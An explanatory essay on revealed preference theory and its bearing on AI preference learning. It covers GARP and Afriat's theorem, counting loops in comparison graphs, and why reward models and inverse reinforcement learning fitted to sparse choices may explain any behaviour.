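# Can inferred human values be tested, or only fitted, when choices are few?

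## Fitting a preference model and testing one

Preference inference means working out what someone wants from what they choose. Economists have studied it since the 1930s, and AI developers now do it on a large scale when they train chatbots on the replies people like or tailor an assistant to one user. The usual method is to assume that a person's choices follow from stable preferences of a certain kind, and then search for the preferences that best reproduce those choices. A good fit is evidence for the assumption only if the person could have made choices that no preferences of that kind would reproduce.

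Suppose an assistant shows a new user three pairs of replies. The user picks a short summary of an article over a long one, a reply to a medical question that cites studies over one that cites nothing, and blunt criticism of a cover letter over a gentler version. The assistant reports that this user values brevity, evidence and candour. Call the pairs A and B, C and D, and E and F, with the user's pick first in each. Any ranking that puts A above B, C above D and E above F reproduces all three choices.

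There are eight ways to answer three two-way questions, though, and in every case a ranking that puts the three picked replies above the three rejected ones fits perfectly. If the user had picked B, D and F, the assistant would have reported a taste for thoroughness, plain assertion and tact, with the same perfect score. Six replies have 720 possible rankings without ties, and by symmetry 90 of them fit each pattern of answers. The user's answers therefore gave the assistant some information, because they cut the possible rankings from 720 to 90. But they are no evidence that the user has a ranking at all, since answers chosen by tossing a coin would also have fitted one.

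### Terms

A *menu* is the set of options offered in one choice, and a *comparison* is a menu of two options. A *questionnaire* is the list of menus a person is asked to choose from, not including the answers. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, separate the questions from the answers because the questions alone can determine whether a test is possible.

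A *preference ordering* is a ranking of options that is complete (any two options can be compared) and transitive (if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C). A *reward function*, which economists call a utility function, assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person wants more. Every reward function yields an ordering, but many reward functions yield the same one. For example, rewards of 3, 2 and 1 rank three replies in the same order as rewards of 100, 2 and 1.

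A *preference model* is a family of possible preferences, and an analyst fits it by picking the member that best matches the choices. The family might contain all orderings of the six replies, or only those reward functions that add up weighted scores for length, citations and tone. Choices are *rationalizable* by a model if at least one member reproduces them exactly. This is a special case of the definition in *General revealed preference theory* (Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya), where data are consistent with a theory if some way of filling in the theory's unobservable parts fits the data. The survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) notes that a consumer who is indifferent between all bundles of goods could buy anything, so a model that allows such indifference fits every dataset. In comparisons, picking A over B will therefore count as ranking A strictly above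 B.

The *empirical content* of a model is what it rules out. Chambers and Echenique (2016), in *Revealed Preference and Model Theory*, describe it as the set of all the theory's falsifiable predictions, and *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (2014) expresses those predictions as claims that certain observations never occur together. For preference orderings, one such prediction is that nobody picks A over B, B over C and C over A. The assistant's three questions share no replies, so no set of answers can violate a prediction of this kind. Basu and Echenique call such a questionnaire "always rationalizable", and the model has no empirical content when it is used.

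### Four questions about a fit

Someone who says that a model "explains" a person's choices may be answering any of four questions, and readers can easily mistake a yes to one for a yes to the others.

To find out whether some preference fits the choices, an analyst searches the model for one that reproduces them. For the assistant's user, the search succeeds immediately.

An analyst can work out from the questionnaire and the model, before anyone has chosen anything, whether the choices could fail to fit. Basu and Echenique imagine Alice, a theorist who wants her theory confirmed, and Bob, a journal editor who suspects her. Alice cannot tamper with the subject's answers, but she can write questions that her theory can fit however the subject answers. Bob can prevent this by demanding a long enough questionnaire. The length he needs depends on the model's VC dimension, which is the size of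 the largest questionnaire for which the model can fit every pattern of answers. An AI developer can create the same problem unintentionally by generating two fresh replies for every question. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) raises the same concern about household spending. If a model allows nearly everything consumers might do, those who satisfy it "could hardly have done otherwise", and the share who pass is a poor basis for judging the model.

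The preference fitted to the assistant's user is one of 90 consistent with the user's choices. A different questionnaire of the same length, in which the user compares every pair among three replies, would narrow the possibilities much further. Six of the eight possible patterns of answers each match exactly one ranking, and the other two are circular and match none. Three such choices can therefore contradict the ordering model, and if they don't, they identify a single ranking. They still don't determine the size of the rewards. Crawford and De Rock write that many types of preferences usually fit consumption data, so the realistic aim is to recover the whole set of them.

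*Does it predict new choices?* Six replies make fifteen pairs, of which the assistant asked about three. The user's answers leave both outcomes possible for each of the other twelve. Even though the user picked A from one pair and rejected D in another, D ranks above A in 15 of the 90 rankings consistent with those answers. To predict that the user would choose A over D, the assistant needs a further rule for choosing among the 90. If it treats them as equally likely, the odds on A are five to one, but the designer supplied that rule. The prediction may still be good, and the analyst can find out by checking it against *held-out choices*, which are kept back from fitting.

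Whether a model fits a user's past choices and whether it predicts later ones are separate questions. If a user's choices contain one cycle in a hundred comparisons, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, no ordering fits them all, yet some ordering may predict nearly all of that user's later choices. Basu and Echenique warn that a very flexible model can also follow the observed choices closely and then predict badly, which statisticians call overfitting.

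### Two ways AI systems infer wants

A *reward model* is a reward function, usually a neural network, that developers fit to comparisons. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe the typical data as triples: a context such as a user's prompt, the response someone preferred, and the response that person rejected. Comparisons are popular because people find them much easier than giving calibrated scores. The standard way to connect rewards with answers is the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the chance of choosing response y over response z in context x depends only on the difference between their rewards:

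P(y over z, given x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a gap of 3 gives about 95 percent. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then use the fitted rewards to train a language model, which learns by trial and error to score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) calls it the predominant method for aligning large language models.

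Adding probabilities to the model does not let the assistant's three questions test it. If the user picked A over B, widening the gap between their rewards brings the probability of that answer as close to 1 as we like, and the same works if the user picked B over A. The model can therefore still fit all eight patterns of answers almost perfectly. The answers also don't determine how A compares with C, since adding ten to the rewards of both A and B changes no fitted probability. Pukdee and colleagues find that how efficiently a reward model learns depends both on connectivity, the extent to which comparisons link the options together, and on how large the gaps in reward are.

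In practice, developers mostly check whether a reward model predicts people's choices. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration (whether answers it rates at 70 percent occur about 70 percent of the time) and the behaviour it leads to. It also warns against treating the raw score as an absolute measure of utility. This advice is sound, but it doesn't address what could have contradicted the model. The labels also have limits. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as judgments people make under instructions and time pressure, on which two reasonable annotators may disagree, and a labeller may reward a confident but wrong answer.

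*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from actions instead of stated comparisons. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high total reward. The inverse problem, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, takes the behaviour and looks for the reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the examples of a marketing analyst with customers' coupon and purchase histories and an engineer who watches expert pilots fly a helicopter. In both, the data are a log of situations and what the person did in them. The analyst or engineer adds a description of how actions change the situation and an assumption about how the person turns wants into actions, typically that they act to earn a high total reward over time, with some randomness. Many of the algorithms then guess a reward function, compute the behaviour it would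 produce, compare that behaviour with the log, and revise the guess.

In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published application they know of. It used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

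More data of the same kind does not make the inferred reward unique, because many reward functions produce identical behaviour. Rawat and Rust give an example that requires no knowledge of the person's aims, in which the reward of each action in each situation is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Under the usual assumption about randomness, this reward perfectly reproduces any observed behaviour. An analyst who places no restrictions on the reward function has therefore tested nothing, even with 110 million trips. Predictions can still be accurate. Rawat and Rust report that an early system, fitted in 2008 to the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the paths in a held-out sample. This is good evidence that the system captured regularities in how the drivers drove, but much weaker evidence about what they wanted, because a different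 reward function could have produced the same predictions.

### Revealed preference theory

The idea that choices should be able to contradict a theory of wants is older than any of this software. In the 1930s economists derived demand from utility, which nobody knew how to measure. Paul Samuelson complained in 1938 that even much of the most modern analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and he looked for restrictions on purchases alone. His condition, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another must not buy the second bundle on another occasion when they can afford the first. It doesn't refer to any state of mind, and a list of prices and purchases can violate it.

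The weak axiom was slightly too weak. Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that the axiom yields some of the restrictions utility theory places on demand but misses one, a symmetry between goods. (Once income is adjusted to offset the price change, a rise in the price of tea must affect purchases of coffee just as a rise in the price of coffee affects purchases of tea.) In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker closed the gap by extending the condition to chains of purchases, so that a shopper who reveals a preference for x over y and for y over z may not reveal one for z over x. The observable conditions then had the same implications for demand as utility theory, so economists could test the theory by checking whether purchases violated those conditions.

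In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases that passes the test. According to Beck, economists now build on these results to project consistent patterns of choice from observed contexts to new ones. A developer does something similar with a reward model, but usually without first checking whether the choices it is fitted to are consistent.

Scholars disagree about Samuelson's motives. Beck presents the 1938 paper as an attempt to eliminate references to utility and preference from economics. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that from about mid-1938 Samuelson advocated ordinal utility, which ranks options without measuring how much more a person wants one than another. The test works on either reading, and an analyst can use it whether they believe preferences are real mental states or only patterns in what people do.

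### What makes choices sparse

Choices are *sparse* when they are few relative to the freedom of the model. Basu and Echenique point out that if the model contains all orderings and no option appears in more than one comparison, every pattern of answers fits, however long the questionnaire. A million comparisons with one pair of replies per prompt are therefore sparse for a reward function that can give each reply its own number. With such data, a reward model can be tested only if it ties the reward of one reply to the reward of another, for example through a rule that only certain features count.

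Two answers can be enough to refute a more rigid model. Suppose a model assumes that each user has an ideal reply length and likes replies less the further they are from it in either direction, which economists call single-peaked preferences. A user chooses between replies of 100 and 200 words, then between replies of 300 and 400. If the user prefers 100 to 200, their ideal must be below 200. If they prefer 400 to 300, it must be above 300. Making both choices therefore contradicts the model, even though the two menus have no option in common. Both answers would fit the model that allows all orderings.

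A theory's freedom also grows with the number of things people choose among. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) measure this freedom as the share of all possible behaviour that the theory permits. In their example, a consumer spends a budget twice, at different prices. With two goods, about 82 percent of the possible pairs of purchases are consistent with maximising some utility function. With three, about 95 percent are. For any fixed number of purchases, the share approaches 100 percent exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices stay within bounds and keep varying across goods. This happens because purchases contradict utility maximisation only when spending is concentrated on particular goods, and when there are many goods, most ways of dividing a budget spread it too thinly for that.

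Having only a handful of comparisons therefore doesn't by itself prevent us from testing what an assistant has learned about a user's tastes. Three answers may be enough to test a model with one adjustable taste, while even three hundred may provide no real test of a model with hundreds.

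## When choices can contradict a preference ordering

Strict choices contradict every preference ordering when they form a cycle. If a user picks reply A over B, B over C and C over A, any ordering that fitted all three picks would have to place A above itself. A finite set of strict choices with no such revealed preference cycle fits at least one ordering exactly.

Conversely, if the choices contain no cycle, some ranking agrees with all of them. At least one reply must be unbeaten, meaning the user never passed it over for another. Otherwise, we could step from any reply to one that beat it, then to one that beat that, and with only finitely many replies we would eventually return to one we had already visited, which would be a cycle. We can therefore put an unbeaten reply at the top of the ranking, set it aside, and repeat the process with the rest. The finished ranking agrees with every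 choice because each reply enters it only after every reply that beat it.

The same argument covers menus of any size. A user who picks A from a menu of A, B and C ranks A above B and above C, but the choice doesn't show how they rank B against C. In 1966 Richter proved a version for cases where the analyst sees every option a person would accept from each menu, and so can see ties. The forbidden pattern is then a cycle with at least one strict preference. His result holds for options of any sort, as *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* points out, so it applies to chatbot replies as well as groceries.

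A cycle of picks contradicts a preference ordering only if the picks are strict, because someone who finds three replies equally good can pick in a circle without being inconsistent. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, also allow people to have no ranking between some options, and do not regard this as irrational. Even so, they show that choices from two-option menus maximise some preference, complete or not, exactly when the choices contain no cycle, so a cycle of strict picks fits no preference.

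### Counting loops before anyone answers

Since only cycles can contradict an ordering, we can check in advance whether answers to a questionnaire could do so. The questionnaire's comparison graph has a point for each option and a line for each compared pair. Each answer adds an arrowhead to a line, pointing from the chosen option to the rejected one. A revealed preference cycle is a loop whose arrows all point the same way round. Answers can therefore contradict the ordering model only if the graph has a loop, and any loop is enough, because a person could answer so that its arrows all point clockwise or all point anticlockwise.

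Counting the loops takes three numbers: m compared pairs, n options, and c connected pieces, where a piece is a set of options that the lines join together. Start with the n points and no lines, so that every option is a piece of its own. Now add the lines one at a time. A line between two separate pieces merges them and lowers the number of pieces by one. A line between two options that are already connected closes a loop. To get from n pieces down to c, exactly n − c lines must have merged pieces. All the others closed loops, and there are

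m − (n − c) = m − n + c

of them. Graph theorists call this the cyclomatic number. It is the number of independent loops, or equivalently the smallest number of lines we would have to erase to leave no loop at all.

| Questionnaire | m | n | c | Independent loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pairs with no reply in common | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| One reference reply against each of five others | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
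| Every pair among three replies | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Six replies compared in a ring | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pair among six replies | 15 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| A million pairs, with two fresh replies each time | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

In the second row, an analyst compares every new reply with the same reference reply. This links all the options and shows which ones the user likes better than the reference, but no answers could contradict an ordering because the comparisons form no loop. A questionnaire on n options can contain at most n − 1 different comparisons without forming a loop, so a contradiction is possible whenever there are at least as many compared pairs as options.

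Laboratory questionnaires often go well past that point. Ok and Tserenjigmid analyse an experiment by Feldman and Rehbeck in which 144 people chose among 27 options in 79 two-option menus. The graph therefore has at least 79 − 27 + 1 = 53 independent loops, and more if it is in several pieces.

The number of independent loops is a limited measure of how demanding a questionnaire is. Four replies compared in every pair have three independent loops but seven loops in all, four triangles and three squares. Random answers are also less likely to produce a contradiction around a longer loop, because every answer around it must point the same way. And some comparisons may lie on no loop. If a user compares every pair among A, B and C, and also compares C with D, only the three answers about A, B and C can produce a contradiction.

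The formula counts each pair of options once, so it leaves out repeated questions. A user who picks A over B on Monday and B over A on Tuesday has also produced a cycle, with only two options in it. Including such cycles means drawing a new line each time the question comes up. They test whether the user answers the same question consistently, but not whether their preferences are transitive, since that takes three options.

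For larger menus, we can draw a point for each menu and each option, and link every menu to the options it contains. A contradiction is possible exactly when this drawing has a loop. Suppose one menu offers A, B and C and another offers A, B and D. The drawing has six links, six points (four options and two menus) and one connected piece, so it has 6 − 6 + 1 = 1 loop. A user who picks A from the first menu and B from the second has ranked A and B each above the other, which no ordering allows. If two menus share only one option, they form no loop, and any pair of picks from them fits some ordering.

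### GARP and Afriat's theorem

A shopper's menu is every bundle of goods they can afford. It contains infinitely many bundles, so the analyst works with their costs instead of listing them. Let pₜ be the prices at observation t and xₜ the bundle the shopper bought. The cost of any bundle x at those prices is pₜ · x, the sum of each price times its quantity.

Bundle xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ if pₜ · xₜ ≥ pₜ · xₛ, meaning that the shopper bought xₜ at prices pₜ when xₛ cost no more. It is strictly revealed preferred if xₛ cost less. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any chain of purchases in which each is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, used this approach to test purchases for consistency with utility maximisation, recover preferences and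 forecast demand, all without assuming a formula for utility.

Two purchases can violate GARP. Suppose someone shops twice for two goods. On the first trip, the goods cost 2 and 1 per unit, and the shopper buys the bundle (2, 0) for 4 when (0, 2) would have cost 2. On the second, the prices are 1 and 2, and the shopper buys (0, 2) for 4 when (2, 0) would have cost 2. Each bundle was bought when the other was cheaper, so each is strictly revealed preferred to the other.

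The word "strictly" in GARP allows ties. If a shopper with 4 to spend at prices (1, 1) buys (4, 0) one day and (0, 4) the next, each bundle is revealed preferred to the other, but neither strictly so, and the purchases satisfy GARP. The shopper may be indifferent between the two. An analyst who wants each purchase to be the unique best choice has to rule out such ties, and *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) states that the right condition is then Houthakker's strong axiom. This axiom forbids all cycles among different bundles, so it is the closest budget counterpart to the rule for strict comparisons.

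Afriat's theorem is the result that makes GARP more than a list of forbidden patterns. For any finite list of purchases, four statements are equivalent:

- Some preference that is never fully satisfied (in a sense explained below) rationalizes the purchases.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every purchase, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
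- Some utility function that is continuous, concave and strictly increasing in every good rationalizes the purchases.

The formulas in the third statement are the Afriat inequalities. uₜ is the utility assigned to the bundle bought at t, and λₜ is the value of money at t, in units of utility per unit of spending. pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ) is the extra amount that xₛ would have cost at the prices of t. Each inequality requires that the utility of xₛ exceed that of xₜ by no more than this extra money was worth. If xₛ would have cost less than xₜ at those prices, its utility must be lower.

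In the example, (0, 2) cost 2 less than (2, 0) at the first prices, so the inequalities require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁. At the second prices, (2, 0) cost 2 less, so they also require u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

Now suppose the same shopper buys (0, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (4, 0) at prices (1, 2). Each purchase costs 4, and the other bundle would have cost 8. Setting both u values to 0 and both λ values to 1 satisfies every inequality, and Afriat's construction uses these values to build a utility function. Each purchase has a formula, uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (x − xₜ), and the utility of any bundle x is the lowest value among the formulas. For a bundle with a units of the first good and b of the second, the utility is the smaller of 2a + b − 4 and a + 2b − 4. Both purchases have a utility of 0. For any bundle the shopper could have afforded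 on either occasion, the formula for that occasion is zero or less, so the bundle's utility is no higher than that of the one they bought.

Checking GARP by computer is easy. Crawford and De Rock describe a method that lists which purchases are directly revealed preferred to which, extends the list along chains, and then searches for a pair in which the bundle lower down the chain was bought when the higher one was strictly cheaper. Alternatively, a linear programming routine can search for numbers that satisfy the Afriat inequalities, which also produces a set of utility levels. With only two goods, there is no need to check longer chains, because a 1958 result by Rose implies that any violation of GARP appears as a direct contradiction between two purchases.

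### Why wanting more matters

Afriat's theorem excludes the shopper who is indifferent between all bundles by assuming *local non-satiation*, which means that every bundle has a better one arbitrarily close to it. The better bundle need not contain more of everything, so the assumption rules out only shoppers who are completely content with some bundle.

Local non-satiation is enough to turn a difference in cost into a strict preference. Suppose a shopper buys x when y costs strictly less. Buying y would leave money over, so the shopper could also afford any bundle close enough to y, and by local non-satiation one of these is better than y. The shopper chose x when that better bundle was available, so x must be strictly better than y. Without the assumption, we could conclude only that x is at least as good as y, and a cycle of such comparisons is consistent with the shopper being indifferent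 among the bundles.

The argument fails when goods come in whole units. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* gives the example of a shopper who buys one unit of the first good at prices (3, 2) and one unit of the second at prices (2, 3). Each time they spend 3 when the other good would have cost 2, which violates GARP. Yet someone who cares only about the total number of units could make both choices. With 3 to spend, they can afford one unit of either good but not two, so saving 1 by buying the cheaper good does not help them. If they could spend the change on something divisible, paying more than necessary would leave them worse off, and Polisson and Quah proved that GARP must then hold.

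The earlier contradiction remains when goods are sold only in whole units, provided the shopper always prefers more. At prices (2, 1), a shopper with 4 to spend could have bought (0, 3), which is (0, 2) plus one more unit. A shopper who chose (2, 0) instead must therefore strictly prefer (2, 0) to (0, 2). At the other prices, the same reasoning shows that the shopper strictly prefers (0, 2) to (2, 0).

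Harbaugh, Krause and Berry faced this problem in *GARP for Kids*. Many of the children they tested could not do the arithmetic needed to stay within a budget, so the study offered them short lists of bundles instead. Local non-satiation guarantees that a better bundle exists nearby, but that bundle may not be on a short list. The researchers therefore assumed that people prefer any bundle with more of one good and no less of the other. Suppose a child picks (3, 2) from a list that includes (2, 4), and picks (2, 3) from a list that includes (4, 2). The first pick implies that the child prefers (3, 2) to (2, 3), because (2, 4) is better than (2, 3). The second implies the opposite, because (4, 2) is better than (3, 2). Under this assumption, the two picks contradict each other even if no bundle appears on both lists.

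If we assume more about what people want, even a single choice can contradict those assumptions. In another example from *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, one good pays out if a fair coin lands heads and the other if it lands tails. At prices (2, 1), someone buys a payment of 1 on heads when the same money would have bought a payment of 2 on tails. A single purchase can't violate GARP, but this one contradicts any preference that favours better odds of larger payments, because the rejected bet offered the same chance of winning twice as much.

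### Why concavity is free

Afriat's theorem shows that if a finite set of choices from ordinary budgets fits any preference that is never fully satisfied, it also fits a concave utility function. Concavity means that a mixture of two bundles has at least the average of their utilities, so a shopper with concave utility never ranks the mixture below both. Economists often assume concavity, but the assumption doesn't make a model easier to contradict with this kind of data.

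A shopper who dislikes mixing goods might have utility a² + b², so four units of one good are worth 16 and two units of each are worth only 8. With 4 to spend, this shopper buys (0, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (4, 0) at prices (1, 2). These are the same consistent purchases as before, and the concave function built from them fits perfectly. But that function ranks (2, 2) above both purchases, although the shopper would rank it below both.

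Observing choices from more budgets would not expose the mistake. At any prices, (2, 2) costs the average of what (4, 0) and (0, 4) cost, so a shopper who can afford the mixture can also afford at least one of the extremes. They will never buy the mixture, and a utility function that fills in the gap will fit what they do buy. Crawford and De Rock make the general point that when budgets are linear, choices in the regions where preferences are not convex could never be observed.

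Two direct questions would reveal this shopper's preference for extremes. Offered (2, 2) against (4, 0), and then (2, 2) against (0, 4), they take the extreme both times. No concave utility function can rank a mixture strictly below both of the bundles it is made from, so these answers rule out concave utility. They are still consistent with a preference ordering, because the comparison graph has no loop. Concavity can also be tested under some kinds of non-linear pricing, and Reny showed in 2015 that an infinite list of purchases can satisfy GARP and still fit no increasing concave function. *Revealed Convex Preference* gives conditions for a strict taste for mixtures that an analyst can check on finite menus.

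Assuming concavity when fitting a utility function to a few shopping trips therefore adds no risk that the purchases will contradict the model. The assumption does affect what the model predicts about bundles like (2, 2), but the purchases don't support that part of the prediction.

### Budgets that never cross

A shopper's purchases can contradict a preference ordering only if relative prices change. If prices stay at (1, 1) while the shopper's income rises from 4 to 6, and the shopper spends all of it each time, the two budget lines are parallel on a chart with one good on each axis. The shopper could still afford the first purchase in the second period, so the second purchase is revealed preferred to the first. The reverse can't be revealed, because the second purchase costs 6 and the shopper had only 4 in the first period. With further periods at incomes of 8 and 10, purchases from richer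 periods are still revealed preferred only to those from poorer ones, so the revealed preferences can't form a cycle.

Budget lines that do not cross cannot produce a GARP violation, even if they are not parallel. In the contradictory example, the first good goes from twice the price of the second to half of it. If income also rises from 4 to 10, every bundle that uses up the second budget would have cost at least 5 at the first prices, so the shopper could not have afforded any of them with the first budget. No pair of purchases can then violate GARP, even though the relative price has changed by a factor of four. With income fixed at 4, the lines cross at four thirds of a unit of each good, but a violation still requires each purchase to fall in the third of its line that lies inside the other budget.

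Varian met this problem in 1982 when he applied the test to national consumption data. Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2001) explain in *Non-Parametric Engel Curves and Revealed Preference* that incomes in such data usually grow much more from one period to the next than relative prices change. Each year's budget line then lies outside the last, and the lines seldom cross. A country's consumption can pass GARP for decades because violations were almost impossible. National totals also hide individual inconsistency. Blundell and colleagues describe a large population in which everyone picks a bundle at random from their budget line. Hardly anyone behaves consistently, but the averages look like the purchases of a single consumer with a standard utility function.

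Their remedy was to choose the budgets themselves. They used British household survey data from 1974 to 1993, covering 22 goods, to estimate what households would have bought at each year's prices with a budget of any size. Starting from one year's bundle, they set the next budget in the sequence just high enough to afford it, then set another just high enough to afford the bundle bought with that budget, and so on. If households never buy less of a good when they have more to spend, this sequence is at least as likely to expose a violation as any other with the same chain of revealed preferences and the same final bundle. The estimated choices satisfied GARP over long periods for most income groups. This is much better evidence for stable preferences than the same result from national totals, although it concerns estimated averages rather than any one household's choices.

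Experimenters can arrange the overlap directly. Harbaugh and colleagues gave each participant eleven lists of bundles of crisps and fruit juice, taken from budget lines that cross. Participants knew they would receive their choice from one list picked at the end, so they had a reason to take every list seriously, and their tastes had little time to change. Among the seven-year-olds, 26 percent had no GARP violations, compared with 62 percent of the eleven-year-olds and 65 percent of the undergraduates. The eleven choices could contradict the model, and for many participants they did. The researchers had first tried economists as the adult group, but most of them kept to the ends of the budget lines because they knew this would satisfy GARP and spare them embarrassment. Consistent choices therefore need not reveal what someone wants from the goods on offer.

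Choices can contradict a preference ordering only if the menus overlap, however many menus there are. Menus can overlap because they share options, because their budget lines cross, or because an assumption implies that something in one menu is better than something in another. The assistant that asked about three separate pairs could test the ordering model with two more questions, B against C and then C against A. The user has already picked A over B, so picking B over C and then C over A would complete a cycle.

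## Models that can explain any behaviour

Those two extra questions test the assistant's model only if the analyst keeps to a single strict ordering of replies. If the user completes the cycle, the analyst could still say that the user likes all three replies equally, values making exactly this series of picks, or switches between two orderings. The analyst could also treat A offered beside B as a different option from A offered beside C. Unless the analyst restricts them, these four explanations would have fitted any other answers too, however many comparisons the user made.

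### Indifference and the zero reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, the counterpart of the shopper who is indifferent between all bundles is a reward of zero for everything. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that every policy, or rule for acting in each situation, is optimal under this reward, so this reward is always a solution. To deal with this, Ng and Russell added criteria in 2000 for choosing among the solutions, favouring reward functions under which the observed action beats the next best one by a wide margin.

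A search for the best reward function can return one even when none explains the choices well. Suppose a driver always goes to café X from home and to café Y from the office, and the two cafés are equally far from each starting point. If the reward depends only on which café she reaches, her trips from home require X to be worth at least as much as Y, and her trips from the office require the reverse. Only equal rewards satisfy both. A search for the reward function that favours her chosen cafés by the widest margin will therefore return one with a margin of zero. Her choices contradict the model if the analyst decided beforehand to require a positive margin, but an analyst who checks only that the search returned a reward function will report success.

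Requiring a positive margin rules out no behaviour if the reward can also depend on where she started. The analyst can then assign a reward of 1 to driving to X from home and to Y from the office, and 0 to the other two trips, which gives a margin of 1. The same method works for any other habits she might have had.

Assumptions about randomness can also rule out the zero reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies people who also gain something from varying their actions. Such a driver would visit each café half the time if her reward were zero, so her fixed habits are evidence against a zero reward. But the model as a whole is no easier to contradict, because Rawat and Rust's reward, the logarithm of each action's probability, still fits whatever she does.

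### Utility over whole histories

A history is the full record of the situations someone faced and what they did in each. An analyst can assign utility 1 to the history that occurred and 0 to every other, which makes whatever the person did optimal. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* gives a version for a complete policy, in which an action earns 1 if the policy would take it after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. Following the policy earns the maximum at every step, and each departure loses a point that later actions can't recover. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, which maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches.

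Several theorems show that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility (the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Shah was responding to people who took this to mean that a highly capable AI system would pursue goals in the world. The twitching creature also maximises expected utility, so that conclusion needs a further assumption about what the utility depends on.

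Utilities of this kind are also useless for prediction. If the analyst assigns a utility of 1 to every history that begins with the user's three picks, every possible fourth pick scores equally well. Such a model has infinite VC dimension, so no questionnaire could be long enough to test it.

The usual remedy is to let utility depend only on the final outcome. Suppose someone trades a mug and a penny for a pen, the pen and a penny for a notebook, and the notebook and a penny for the original mug. They end up with the same mug and three pence less. A utility function over histories can explain this by ranking that sequence of trades above every other. A utility function over final holdings can't explain it if utility always rises with money, because refusing every trade would have left the person with the mug and the three pence. The analyst has to assume both that only final holdings matter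 and that more money is always better. Without the second assumption, the person might have wanted to be three pence poorer.

Under the first assumption alone, the test is again a search for cycles. The post *a simple toy coherence theorem* infers preferences between states of the world from a policy, in a setting without uncertainty. If these preferences contain no cycle, the analyst can rank the states just as we ranked the replies. The policy is then optimal when each state's value is its position in the ranking. According to the post, the proof fails when the agent is unsure which state it is in.

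### Outcomes cut finely

Some choices that violate the ordering model seem sensible. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss two examples that Amartya Sen published in 1993. In the first, a guest offered three slices of cake takes the middle-sized one, but takes the smallest when the largest isn't offered. The first choice implies that the guest prefers the middle slice to the smallest, and the second implies the reverse. In the other example, someone would rather have tea at an acquaintance's home than stay away, but stays away when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine.

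The guest is being polite, and the offer of cocaine reveals something about the host. Sen argued that there is more to rationality than satisfying formal conditions on choice. A defender of preference orderings can reply that the analyst has described the options badly. Having tea with someone who offers only tea is a different outcome from having tea with someone who also offers cocaine. The two menus then share only the option of staying away, so the choices no longer conflict.

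This defence can explain too much. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (2024) describes an example that the philosopher John Broome used in 1991 and again in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone climbing. If we split staying at home into a cowardly version and an innocent one, the cycle becomes an ordering, from most to least preferred: innocent home, Rome, mountaineering, cowardly home.

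Broome noticed that the same method removes any cycle. If someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A, the analyst can replace A with two options, "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". The preferences then form a chain instead of a cycle. If every option is labelled with its menu, no option appears in two different menus, and any questionnaire becomes a set of unconnected questions. Baccelli and Mongin quote the psychologist Amos Tversky, who wrote in 1975 that, without constraints on such redescriptions, decision theory "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

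Broome replies that rationality requires more than consistency. A rational person must be indifferent between two outcomes unless they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one. Suppose it makes no real difference whether Maurice stays at home after turning down Rome or after turning down the mountains. He must then be indifferent between the two versions of home. But he ranks home after turning down Rome above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above home after turning down the mountains. By transitivity, he prefers the first version of home to the second, which violates the requirement. If cowardice does make the second version worse, he hasn't violated it. His choices can't show which is right, and nobody can offer him a choice between the two versions, because which one he gets depends on what else is on offer.

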